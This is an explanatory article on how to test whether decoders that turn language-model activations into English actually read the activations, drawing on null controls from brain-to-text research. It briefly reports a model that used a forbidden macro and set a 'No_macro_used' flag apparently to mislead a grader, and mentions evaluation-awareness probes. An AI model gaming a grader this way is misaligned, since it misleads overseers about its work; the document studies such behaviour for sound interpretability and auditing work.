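# How to validate decoders that turn neural network activations into natural language

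## What are these decoders, and what could their text be based on?

Activation verbalization is a family of methods for studying the inside of a language model. One language model receives numbers that another has computed partway through a text, and describes them in English. These methods are attractive because anyone can read the result, whereas most older tools return scores, word lists or diagrams that a specialist has to interpret. AI companies already rely on these descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe the newest kind of verbalizer as common in audits of models before release. They cite an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in which the tool found apparent reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

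A language model can write a plausible account of nearly anything. Its description of an activation may reflect information in the activation, or it may be a guess the model would have made without it. You can't tell which from the text alone, so you need to know something about how the decoders work and what their text could be based on.

### Activations, layers, positions and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ is called an activation, usually written $h_\ell^t$. Each layer updates the list at every position using information from earlier positions, so the activation at the last word of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence. It can also carry facts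 the model has recalled from training, as well as preparation for words it has yet to write. The model under study is called the target model.

The standard tool for reading activations is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the linear form as $\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$, where researchers fit the weights $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If a probe trained to predict whether a film review is favourable does well on new reviews, the activations contain that information, though the target model may never use it. Somebody must choose the property and collect the labels in advance, which limits what a probe can find but also limits the errors it can make. A sentiment probe can get the sentiment wrong, but unlike a verbalizer,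 it cannot make up a story about the reviewer.

### Patching an activation into a prompt

The simplest verbalizers need no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes an activation from one run of a model and inserts it into another run, whose prompt is designed to elicit a description of what the activation encodes. To read the activation at the word "CEO", for instance, the method runs the target model on a sentence containing the word and saves the activation at some layer. It then starts a second run on a prompt made of repetitions, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", replaces the activation at the question mark with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. Because the prompt sets a pattern of repeating each item, the next word should name what the saved activation encodes. Another prompt, "The capital of X is", can test whether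 a country's capital is extractable from the activation of the country's name when that activation is inserted in place of X.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method layer by layer to the last word of "Alexander the Great", and the descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression to Alexander himself. They interpret this as the model gradually working out whom the phrase refers to. That may be right, but "Great Britain" is also a natural continuation for a language model that has received little more than the word "Great". More generally, they acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information that the saved activation never held. The method does guarantee that nothing from the original sentence beyond the saved activation reaches the description.

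In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) use the same idea to get whole sentences. Their prompt has a placeholder, which they replace with the activation, followed by a request to repeat or summarize the message. In their experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they repeated the placeholder five times and replaced it at layer 3. The weakness of both methods, as Barez and colleagues explain, is that an ordinary language model is not trained to decode activations inserted from elsewhere. The patch can put the model in a state unlike those it saw in training, and its description then distorts or loses information that the activation held.

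### Training on questions and answers

The obvious remedy is to train the verbalizer to decode activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) do this in *LatentQA* with question-and-answer pairs. They give the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate or to show a little "triumphant hubris", and store its activations. Another language model writes questions about how the assistant behaves and answers that follow from the instruction. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, receives activations from layer 15 at its own layer 0, and learns to produce the answers. It could do this just by reading the instruction from the activations at the instruction's own positions, so Pan and colleagues mask those positions in part of the data. In those examples, the verbalizer has to use the activations from the conversation that follows.

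Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training and gave the resulting models their name. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that takes activations plus any question in plain English. The prompt states the layer, then has one placeholder per activation, then the question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation to whatever the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

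$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \cdot \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the activation from the target model, and the double bars denote length. Dividing $v_i$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\|h_i\|$ makes the added vector as long as $h_i$. Activations from different layers vary greatly in size, and this step brings them to a scale the oracle can handle. Pan and colleagues replace the oracle's activation, but Karvonen and colleagues add to it because replacement made the activations grow excessively during training.

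The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are Pan and colleagues' instruction questions, and others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. The rest require the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations in the source text. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training takes only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, an oracle that learns to predict the preceding tokens learns to recover the target model's input, and it could use that skill even when a question is about something other than that input.

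### Training on a round trip through text

Question-and-answer training works only where researchers already know the right answer, but natural language autoencoders don't need known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a verbalizer turns an activation into text and a second model, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried a lot of information about it.

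The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its fixed prompt asks for four or five snippets describing a vector, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding (the list of numbers with which a token enters the network). The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after layer $\ell$, the layer under study. It reads the description inside a prompt of its own, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its activation at the final token into a guess at the original. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

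$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2\,\right]$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer, $z$ a description sampled from it, and $AR$ the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of one activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

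Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the error from guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$ regardless of the text. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of the error from guessing the mean. Both vectors are first scaled to length one, so the squared distance between them is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the measure therefore captures direction and ignores the activation's length.

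The loss doesn't require the text to be readable English, or to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and some of their early runs drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. To get readable text, they first train both models on summaries written by a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, before the round-trip training begins. They cut a text off at a random point, save the target model's activation at the last token, and ask Claude for the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. For one sample text, which breaks off mid-title at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary includes the need to complete the dynasty's name and the style of a formal historical chronicle. During the later training, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler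 divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries.

In the warm start, the verbalizer learns to imitate summaries that Claude writes from the text, without seeing the activation. Claude guesses what a reader of that text would have in mind, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. After this stage, the verbalizer's descriptions already reach an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Round-trip training raises that to between 0.6 and 0.8, so a verbalizer that has only learned to imitate summaries of the input can get about half of the final score.

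Newer versions change the verbalizer's inputs and the training reward. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, the verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers of the model Qwen3-8B and a learned blend of activations from earlier positions, while the reconstructor still rebuilds a single layer. For the last 50 training steps, another language model also rewards statements that are verifiably true of the text and penalizes false ones.

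### Four things an answer can rest on

The following example is adapted from Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* A target model has learned during training that Alice Harlow is Norwegian. It processes the sentence "Alice Harlow took the night train to see her parents." An analyst gives a verbalizer the activation at the last word, asks which country Alice comes from, and gets the answer "Norway".

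The answer may rest on **the content of the activation**. In this case, the target model retrieved the fact that Alice is Norwegian while processing her name, and the verbalizer read that fact from the activation. This is the result researchers hope for. Li and colleagues call such information privileged, meaning that one can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting the model. Secrets that researchers plant in a model therefore make good test material. Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to hint at a word without ever writing it, so the word appears nowhere in the text their oracle could recover.

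It may rest on **the input text**. Suppose the sentence had ended "her parents in Bergen". The verbalizer could recover "Bergen" from the activation and work out the country itself, even if the target model had never connected Alice with Norway. The verbalizer needed the activation and did read it, but the analyst already had the sentence and could have found the country in an atlas. Recovering the input and answering from it is called text inversion. It can involve calculations as well as facts. A verbalizer that recovers an arithmetic problem from an activation can solve it, and its output then attributes the result to the target model, which may not have reached it. The autoencoder's format limits text inversion somewhat, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, so the descriptions can't copy everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still find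 descriptions that quote the input word for word.

The text may be based on **the decoder's own knowledge**. The verbalizer recovers only the name from the activation, and the fact about Norway comes from its own training. Most verbalizers begin as copies of their target model, so the two have usually learned the same facts, and the substitution is detectable only when their knowledge differs. The analyst then gets information about the verbalizer instead of the target model.

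The text may also rest on **cues in the question**. "Is Alice Norwegian?" already suggests an answer, so a verbalizer that leans towards "yes" can give it without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering oracles, simple rewordings of the question moved scores by about ten percent in either direction. One oracle, given a query about bypassing electronic locks, explained the target's answer with an invented account of memorable brand names. They therefore give more weight to unprompted descriptions. This seems sound up to a point, because an autoencoder receives no question to echo, but its prompt still requires four or five snippets, whether or not the activation contains enough information for them.

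"Norway" is the correct answer in all of these cases, so checking it against the facts cannot show where it came from. This is why a decoder can score well on some benchmarks without access to activations, as Li and colleagues found. Telling the sources apart requires cases built so that they would produce different answers. Real output can also mix sources within one sentence, with a name from the activation, a profession from the decoder's memory and a motive from the question.

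### How a weak signal becomes a fluent sentence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why fluency says so little about the source. Write $z$ for a possible answer, $h$ for the activation and $q$ for the question. An ideal decoder would produce answers with probability

$$P(z \mid h, q) = \frac{P(h \mid z, q)\; P(z \mid q)}{P(h \mid q)}$$

The factor $P(z \mid q)$ is the language prior, the probability of the answer before the decoder receives the activation. The factor $P(h \mid z, q)$ measures how well the activation fits the answer, and it is the only factor through which the activation can make one answer more likely than another.

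In an example with invented numbers, a decoder knows only that an English sentence mentions an Alice, and it gives a 50 percent probability that she comes from the United States and 2 percent that she comes from Norway, with other countries sharing the rest. It then reads an activation that is five times as probable if Alice is Norwegian as if she comes from anywhere else. The probability of Norway rises to $5 \times 0.02 / (5 \times 0.02 + 0.98)$, or about 9 percent, while that of the United States falls to about 46 percent. The activation contained a real signal and the decoder used it correctly, yet its most likely answer is still "the United States", stated as fluently as any other. The activation would have to be more than 25 times as probable under Norway for the correct answer to become the most likely one. With no signal at all, the output would reflect only the prior. A leading question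 also makes the answer it names more likely, because it raises that answer's prior, $P(z \mid q)$.

So even a well-trained decoder can invent details. A model that learns by imitating answers does best on its training objective by matching these probabilities. When it samples a reply, it names a particular country, whereas a cautious human reader would say that the evidence was thin.

The prior also gains ground as a sentence goes on, because each new word depends on the words already written. Chen and colleagues noticed this with a description that read "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". Perhaps the activation held all of that. Perhaps it held only the mountain, and the tourism followed from the mountain's name. To separate the two they score each word $t_i$ by the difference the activation makes to its probability:

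$$\text{score}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

where $I$ is the prompt and $t_{<i}$ the words so far. A score near zero means the word would have come anyway. The measure is cheap and it deals directly with the prior. What it cannot do is distinguish privileged information from text inversion, because a word that the decoder recovered from the input also depends on the activation and also scores high.

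### Three kinds of claim

A decoder's output usually mixes statements that need quite different evidence. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths that the hidden state determines, and truths about the whole process that produces the model's output, including what the model plans or intends. A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues includes all three. During training, the model Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" to its script, set to "True". Descriptions from an autoencoder referred to a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it.

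The claim that the script contains the variable is about the text, and anyone can check it by reading the script. The claim that the activation encodes the idea of a grader is about the model's internal state. The script mentions no grader, so reading it cannot settle this claim, but a probe trained on other examples could support it. The claim that the model set the variable in order to mislead is about what the model was doing and why. Even if the activation represents a grader, the model could still have set the variable for a more ordinary reason, such as habit. Testing this claim would require changing the circumstances, for example by making it clear that nobody will grade the work, and observing whether the model still sets the variable.

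When designing a test, it is easy to confuse claims about the text with claims about what influenced the model's answer. Two evaluations that used a small black square to mark an option in multiple-choice questions show the difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a model about 30 questions in which the square marked either the correct option every time or a wrong option every time, and checked whether the descriptions stated which, a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing marked the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong one in the 31st. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and ran the model again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it, and a good description of the original activation should have mentioned that influence. Checking this kind of claim requires knowing what the model would have answered without the mark, which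 the transcript doesn't show.

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, so most published accuracy figures measure those. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could examine autoencoders' false statements only when they were about the input, and they note that their results do not extend to statements about the model's thinking. A decoder could score well on claims about the input by recovering the prompt, and still be wrong about everything an auditor wanted to learn from it.

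## How did brain researchers find that some text decoders were not reading the brain?

Brain researchers met this problem first. Non-invasive brain recordings are so noisy that a decoder needs a language model to fill in the wording. In the early 2020s, several groups reported systems that turned such recordings into sentences, but when other researchers tested them, some scored just as well on noise as on real recordings. *Brain-to-text*, which decoded speech from implanted electrodes in 2015, had already measured how well its language model did without neural information, but several influential later studies left that measurement out.

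### A decoder that passed its controls

Tang, LeBel, Jain and Huth (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, had people listen to stories in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow as a proxy for neural activity. They then tried to recover new stories from the scans. A burst of neural activity raises and lowers blood flow over about ten seconds, while speech contains several words a second, so every image mixes the effects of many words and a decoder can't read them off one by one. Tang and colleagues instead generated candidate wordings and checked which would best explain the scan.

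A language model, the early GPT-1, proposes likely next words. An encoding model then predicts the brain activity that each candidate wording should cause. It takes GPT-1's internal representation of the words and maps it, by a linear regression fitted to the same person's earlier scans, to an expected response at 10,000 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. (The number comes from Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Thought*, who rebuilt the pipeline.) With $r$ for the recorded response, $\hat r(s)$ for the response predicted from wording $s$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the noise, the score of a candidate is

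$$\log P(r \mid s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r-\hat r(s))^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\hat r(s)) + \text{constant}$$

so a wording scores well if the activity it predicts is close to the activity in the scan.

The decoder combines the two models through beam search, which keeps a list of candidate transcripts. A separate model estimates from the scan when each new word occurs. At each new word, the language model, GPT-1, extends every transcript in several ways, the encoding model scores the extensions, and the decoder keeps only the best. In terms of Bayes' rule, GPT-1 supplies the language prior and the encoding model supplies the evidence. Because the two models are separate, researchers can switch one off and test the other alone.

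To find out what counts as chance, Tang and colleagues made null sequences, which are transcripts from the same language model and search with the brain-based scores removed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a similar Chinese decoder and describe the procedure in detail in *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings*. They ran the search 200 times with random scores and used the brain data only to estimate how many characters the person had heard. The average similarity between these 200 texts and the true one is the score to expect from fluent Chinese of the right length, produced without brain data about the content.

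Without a null, the scores of such decoders are hard to interpret. Suvakovic and colleagues list the original English decoder at 0.23 to 0.25 on BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of decoded words that also occur in the true text, and at 0.16 to 0.17 on METEOR, which also gives credit for related word forms and synonyms. Such low scores don't necessarily mean the decoder got the meaning wrong, because a good paraphrase can share few words with the original. In the Chinese data, the null sequences for one participant scored 0.167 on BLEU and the decoder scored 0.216. The gap was wider on a measure of sentence meaning, 0.268 against 0.413, but very small on BERTScore, another popular measure, at 0.519 against 0.536. A reader who saw only the 0.536 might think the decoder got half of the meaning right, but the null sequences scored nearly as high without using evidence from the brain.

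The same results show that a well-designed decoder can still fail. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also tested a linear decoder of the kind Tang and colleagues used, trained on two and a half hours of scans per person. For three of the six participants they tabulate, it scored below the null on at least one measure.

Besides showing that their decoder beat a null, Tang and colleagues tested what happened when they removed each of its ingredients. When they replaced the brain-based scores with random ones, decoding dropped to chance. When they reset the linguistic context, so that the decoder lost the words it had already produced, performance dropped only temporarily. If the language model had been producing the story by itself, resetting the context should have hurt performance more than randomizing the scores.

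Another of their experiments, run out of concern for mental privacy, also works as a control. Some participants named animals or told themselves a different story while a recorded one played, Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, a summary for the US National Institutes of Health. The decoder could then no longer reproduce the recorded story, although the audio and the language model were the same and only the listener's mental activity had changed. A decoder also failed on people it had not been trained on, though Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, have since worked on transferring decoders between people.

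### Giving the decoder the right answer, one word late

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. It is cheap and portable, but its signal is poor. The usual EEG-to-text system trains a network end to end rather than searching over candidates. An encoder turns the EEG for each word into a vector, and a pretrained language model, such as BART or T5, writes a sentence from those vectors. The same set of weights handles both the prior and the evidence, as in a verbalizer, so researchers cannot simply remove the language model.

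Many of these systems scored highly because of teacher forcing, which means giving a language model the correct previous words when it predicts the next one. Engineers normally do this during training, because a model that had to build on its own early mistakes would learn slowly. It becomes a problem when it continues during the test. If $x$ is the recording, $w_t$ is the correct word at position $t$ and $\hat w_t$ is the model's own choice, a valid test samples from $P(w_t \mid \hat w_{<t}, x)$, while a teacher-forced test uses $P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x)$. A model that receives "the cat sat on the" can predict "mat" without any brain data. If it predicts "sofa" instead, the test replaces that with "mat" before the model predicts the next word.

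Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, measured how much this mattered. They took a well-known EEG-to-text design and a standard dataset, ZuCo, in which people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. They trained each model on real EEG or on random numbers, tested it on real EEG or on random numbers, and scored every combination with and without teacher forcing. No sentence appeared in both training and test data. These are the BLEU-1 scores, in percent, for two of their three language models:

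| Training input | Test input | BART, teacher forcing | BART, own words | T5, teacher forcing | T5, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 | 43.50 | 16.64 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 | 43.53 | 15.42 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 | 43.47 | 15.95 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 | 43.63 | 15.54 |

Teacher forcing nearly triples the score, while the type of input barely changes it within each BART column. The BART model trained and tested without brain recordings scored slightly higher than the one trained and tested on EEG.

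Training a model on noise is as important as testing one on it. If researchers only feed noise to a finished decoder, a drop in its score is ambiguous, because the decoder may malfunction on inputs unlike those it trained on. A model trained on noise can learn the dataset's patterns and vocabulary but gets no information from the brain, so its score is the proper null for the whole method.

For a review that called a film not particularly good but not monstrous either, the EEG model with teacher forcing produced "'s a a bad good movie, but it is it bad bad. one." The noise model produced exactly the same string. Without teacher forcing, the EEG model wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise model wrote that he was educated at the University of Virginia. Both models had learned to produce sentences typical of the many short biographies on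 Wikipedia.

When T5 writes from its own previous words, however, it consistently scores about a point higher with EEG than with noise. It also scores higher with EEG on a second selection of reading tasks (16.76 against 16.26). Jo and colleagues give no error bars, so the difference could be chance or a trace of signal. Any such signal would be far too weak to support the sentences these systems produce.

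In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with eight models, including systems designed for EEG and a large model pretrained on EEG recordings. On ZuCo, they could not distinguish the scores for real EEG from the scores for noise, so the failure is not limited to one architecture.

### A blind control and a leaking clock

Teacher forcing is easy to spot once researchers know to look for it, but two studies from 2026 found decoders whose scores came from less obvious sources.

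Suvakovic and colleagues built the first of these decoders themselves. They connected fMRI scans to a frozen Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters and had it pick the next word of a story from 100 candidates. It chose correctly 42.86 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing. They then ran a blind control by setting all the fMRI inputs to zero, and accuracy stayed at about 43 percent. When they restored the scans and removed the preceding words of the story, accuracy fell to roughly zero, because Llama had been continuing the text.

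The researchers had anticipated that the model might ignore the scans. During training they blanked out half of the words in the prompt, hoping to make it use the scans, but this was not enough. Their other diagnostics would not have revealed the problem either. The model produced 73 different words over 214 time windows, which they took as a sign that it was not just repeating a few words, but its output was about as varied with the scans set to zero. Its BERTScore for single windows was 0.888, higher than the roughly 0.81 of the decoder by Tang and colleagues, which does use the brain. The two tasks differ, so the comparison shows only that the score means little by itself. The test may also have been very small, since 15 and 19 correct answers out of 35 would give the reported 42.86 percent and the top-10 figure of 54.29 percent.

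A blind control with zeros would have missed the other case, which involved magnetoencephalography (MEG), a method that records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) reported a decoder that outperformed existing methods in tests on 723 participants. The decoder cuts a three-second window out of the recording at the start of each word and processes all the windows of a sentence together. Processing them together improved accuracy by half, on average, compared with processing each window alone. The natural explanation was that the network used the sentence's context.

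Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found a duller one. People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap and contain the same stretch of signal at different places. If $x_i$ is the window for word $i$ and the next word starts $d$ samples later, then

$$x_i[n+d] = x_{i+1}[n]$$

wherever the windows overlap. A network can find $d$ by sliding one window along the other until they match. That gives it the time between the two words, which is close to the duration of the first word, and duration narrows down which word it was, since "the" takes less time to say than "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious". The content of the signal is irrelevant to this trick.

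To test the explanation, the researchers trained the same decoder on several kinds of input. They measured its accuracy on the fifty most frequent words, counting each word equally, so guessing would score about 2 percent. With real MEG from one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech, joint decoding reached 22.3 percent. With a continuous artificial signal that was unrelated to the speech but cut at the true word onsets, it reached 22.0 percent. A model given only the intervals between words reached 22.9 percent. When the researchers generated a new artificial signal for every window, which removes the overlap, accuracy fell to 5.8 percent.

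Most people would use independent noise in every window as a control, and here it would have seemed to show that the brain contributed more than 16 points. A control has to keep everything about the input except the information under test, and researchers can only do that if they have thought about what else the input contains. The original results also provide supporting evidence. In two of the nine datasets that d'Ascoli and colleagues analysed, every word stayed on screen for the same time, so duration carried no information. Joint decoding brought no improvement in those two datasets.

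### What a failed decoder leaves open

A noise control tests one trained system on one dataset. If that system ignores its input, the input may still contain information that another system could use, so these results don't rule out text decoding from outside the skull. In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply the same caution to studies without controls. They argue that such studies establish neither the presence nor the absence of a capability.

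The timing study contains the best argument for this reply. Jayalath and Parker Jones removed the shortcut by decoding each word's window separately. Accuracy on single words fell to 9.5 percent, but the remaining accuracy came from the brain, and the predictions combined well with other evidence. They averaged the predictions from five recordings of the same word and used a language model to choose among the resulting sentences. On 100 short sentences of the kind a patient might need, with a vocabulary of 92 words, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the true length) was 36.6 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for the language model alone and 74.3 percent for the brain decoder alone.

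How much the brain recording appears to add depends on the control used for comparison. In the researchers' further controls, the combined system had an error rate of 97.1 percent with noise in place of MEG and 88.3 percent with real predictions shuffled between words. Both are worse than the language model alone, presumably because the system gives false evidence as much weight as it would give true evidence. Comparing the 36.6 percent error rate with real MEG to 97.1 percent would therefore overstate what the brain adds. The fair comparison is with the language model's 73.8 percent, the best result available without a recording, and the decoder still halves it. The test conditions were generous, however. The system knew when each word began and how many words there were, and the researchers assembled the sentences from separately recorded words. A prompt describing the patient's situation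 also accounted for a good part of the gain, since the error rate was 55.2 percent with a generic prompt.

*BrainLLM* (2023), an fMRI system that continues a text with the help of brain scans, also used shuffled recordings as its control. Shuffled scans are a stricter control than zeros because they have the same statistics as real scans but belong to the wrong moment. The correct scan had a real but modest effect. The system gave the true continuation a higher probability with the correct scan than with a shuffled one in 65 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with the 50 percent expected if the scans were useless.

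The positive evidence for EEG is weaker than Zhang, Bao and colleagues suggest. They blame the earlier failures on the ZuCo dataset. A person's EEG drifts from day to day, and ZuCo does not have people reread the same sentence in a later session, so a model cannot learn which part of the signal belongs to the sentence. They recorded two participants who silently recalled sentences over eight days, repeating each sentence four or sixteen times. Instead of scoring the decoded text, they measured the correlation between a vector computed from the EEG and a vector computed from the true sentence. Their best model reached 17.13 percent with EEG and 6.51 percent with noise.

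The gap may be overstated, because the researchers seem to have reused the noise scores from ZuCo. For all eight models, the noise scores on the two datasets are identical to two decimals, which is unlikely for separate runs on different sentences. The new dataset repeats its sentences between training and test, so a model trained on noise could learn that small set and might score higher there than it did on ZuCo. Ordinary text scores still barely differ between the two inputs on the repeated sentences, with BLEU-1 at 16.23 for EEG and 16.04 for noise in the same model.

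A simpler analysis in the same study is more persuasive to my mind than the benchmark, and it involves no decoder at all.

It measures how alike two EEG recordings are. For one person on different days, similarity averaged 18.27 percent when the sentence was the same and 17.70 percent when it was different. Between different people, it averaged 14.29 percent for the same sentence and 14.76 percent for different sentences. If there is a signal, it is small and specific to each person. Zhang, Bao and colleagues estimate that matching the quality of machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence.

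Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-CLIPLM*, argue that EEG can support text decoding if the system decodes keywords instead of whole sentences. Their system matches the EEG for each word to a list of 100 keywords and keeps the five most confident matches in reading order. A language model then writes a sentence around them, with the help of similar sentences from the ZuCo collection. The result counts as correct if the true sentence is among its five closest matches in a pool of 300 to 400. This happened 67.6 percent of the time with keywords from EEG, 12.3 percent with random keywords, and 91.2 percent with keywords taken from the true sentence.

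Yang, Tian and colleagues conclude that the EEG contributes information specific to the sentence. Decoding keywords is a sensible response to a weak signal, and it could explain why they succeed on a dataset where eight other models did no better with EEG than with noise. But random keywords are too weak a baseline, because a keyword decoder that had learned nothing from EEG would still pick words that are common in the collection or at that position in a sentence. The study lacks the control that Jo and colleagues introduced, which here would be a keyword decoder trained and tested on noise with the same word boundaries. Those boundaries come from eye tracking, so the system also receives the number and order of the words a person looked at.

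Two details in the results add to the doubt. Even with random keywords, the system scores well above chance, since five random picks from the pool would include the true sentence less than 2 percent of the time. The paper also gives 67.6 percent as the accuracy of both the keyword stage and the finished sentences, which makes it hard to tell how well the keyword stage read the EEG. The paper claims only to recover sentences from a fixed pool, but it remains unproven that the system uses the EEG to recover them.

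### Where the comparison with networks holds, and where it fails

The findings from the brain studies apply to verbalizers where both kinds of decoder combine a strong language model, an input that may or may not inform it, and a score that rewards plausible text. The brain decoders most similar to verbalizers are the end-to-end systems, such as the EEG models and the Llama model with fMRI inputs. Training did not force these systems to use the recording, and readers could not tell from the varied, fluent output that it did not depend on the recording. The same failure can occur when the input is a network's activations.

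In other respects, networks are much easier to study than brains. Activations contain no measurement noise. The same text run through the same network gives the same numbers, apart from rounding, so researchers don't need sixteen repetitions to find the stable part of the signal. When a verbalizer fails, measurement noise can't be the cause, although the chosen layer or position may lack the information. Researchers can also change one word of the input and rerun the network with everything else fixed, whereas a person who hears a story twice is not in the same state the second time. And they can edit an activation directly, which they can't do with a listener in a scanner, and observe whether the verbalizer's description and the target model's behaviour change together.

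The harder problem is that a verbalizer that starts as a copy of its target model will often guess what the target believes without reading its activations. GPT-1 has no special knowledge of the person in the scanner, so its guesses have no particular reason to match that person's thoughts. A null run of the verbalizer can therefore score high on exactly the facts an analyst hopes to read, and a correct answer is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the activations than it would be for a brain decoder.

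Brain decoders and verbalizers also serve different purposes. Tang and colleagues did not give their decoder the story, so recovering the story was the goal. A verbalizer that recovers the text behind the activations has only done text inversion, but it would still do better with real activations than with zeros, noise or shuffled activations. It would therefore pass every control that showed some brain decoders were not reading the brain.

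## How well does the decoder do without the real activation?

To get a null model, researchers run a decoder on an input that lacks the information being tested and score its output as usual. A verbalizer's score is evidence that it reads something from the activation only if it beats the null model's score, and even then the verbalizer may still be doing text inversion. Researchers can remove the information in several ways, each of which rules out a different explanation for a good score.

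### What to put in place of the activation

The simplest null model gives the decoder its usual prompt with **no activation** inserted at the placeholder. If the score stays the same, the question and the decoder's own knowledge are enough to produce it. One activation oracle sometimes revealed more about censored topics without activations than with them. Inserting a vector of zeros is not equivalent to inserting nothing. The insertion formula used by Karvonen and colleagues divides by the vector's length, so it is undefined for zeros. In methods that replace the decoder's own activation, zeros delete something the decoder may need.

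A **random vector of matched norm** has the same length as a real activation but points in an arbitrary direction. It tests whether any disturbance of that size would produce the same answer. For activation oracles, the match is automatic because the formula rescales every inserted vector. Probes have a similar control, in which a random direction replaces the trained one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used it on probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, with 100 prompts from a benchmark and 100 from real conversations. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than one of the other kind. Random directions stayed near 0.5, or chance level, at every layer of six models. So the trained direction matters, although it could still be detecting some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their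 style.

Random vectors are a weak baseline because real activations occupy a small part of the space, and a random direction almost certainly falls outside it. The decoder may write nonsense simply because the input is strange. A more realistic baseline is a **random vector of matched covariance**, drawn from the normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(\bar h, \Sigma)$, where $\bar h$ and $\Sigma$ are the estimated mean and covariance of real activations. These vectors vary in the same directions as real activations, and by similar amounts, but correspond to no text. If the decoder does better with real activations than with these vectors, it is not responding only to the mean and covariance of the data.

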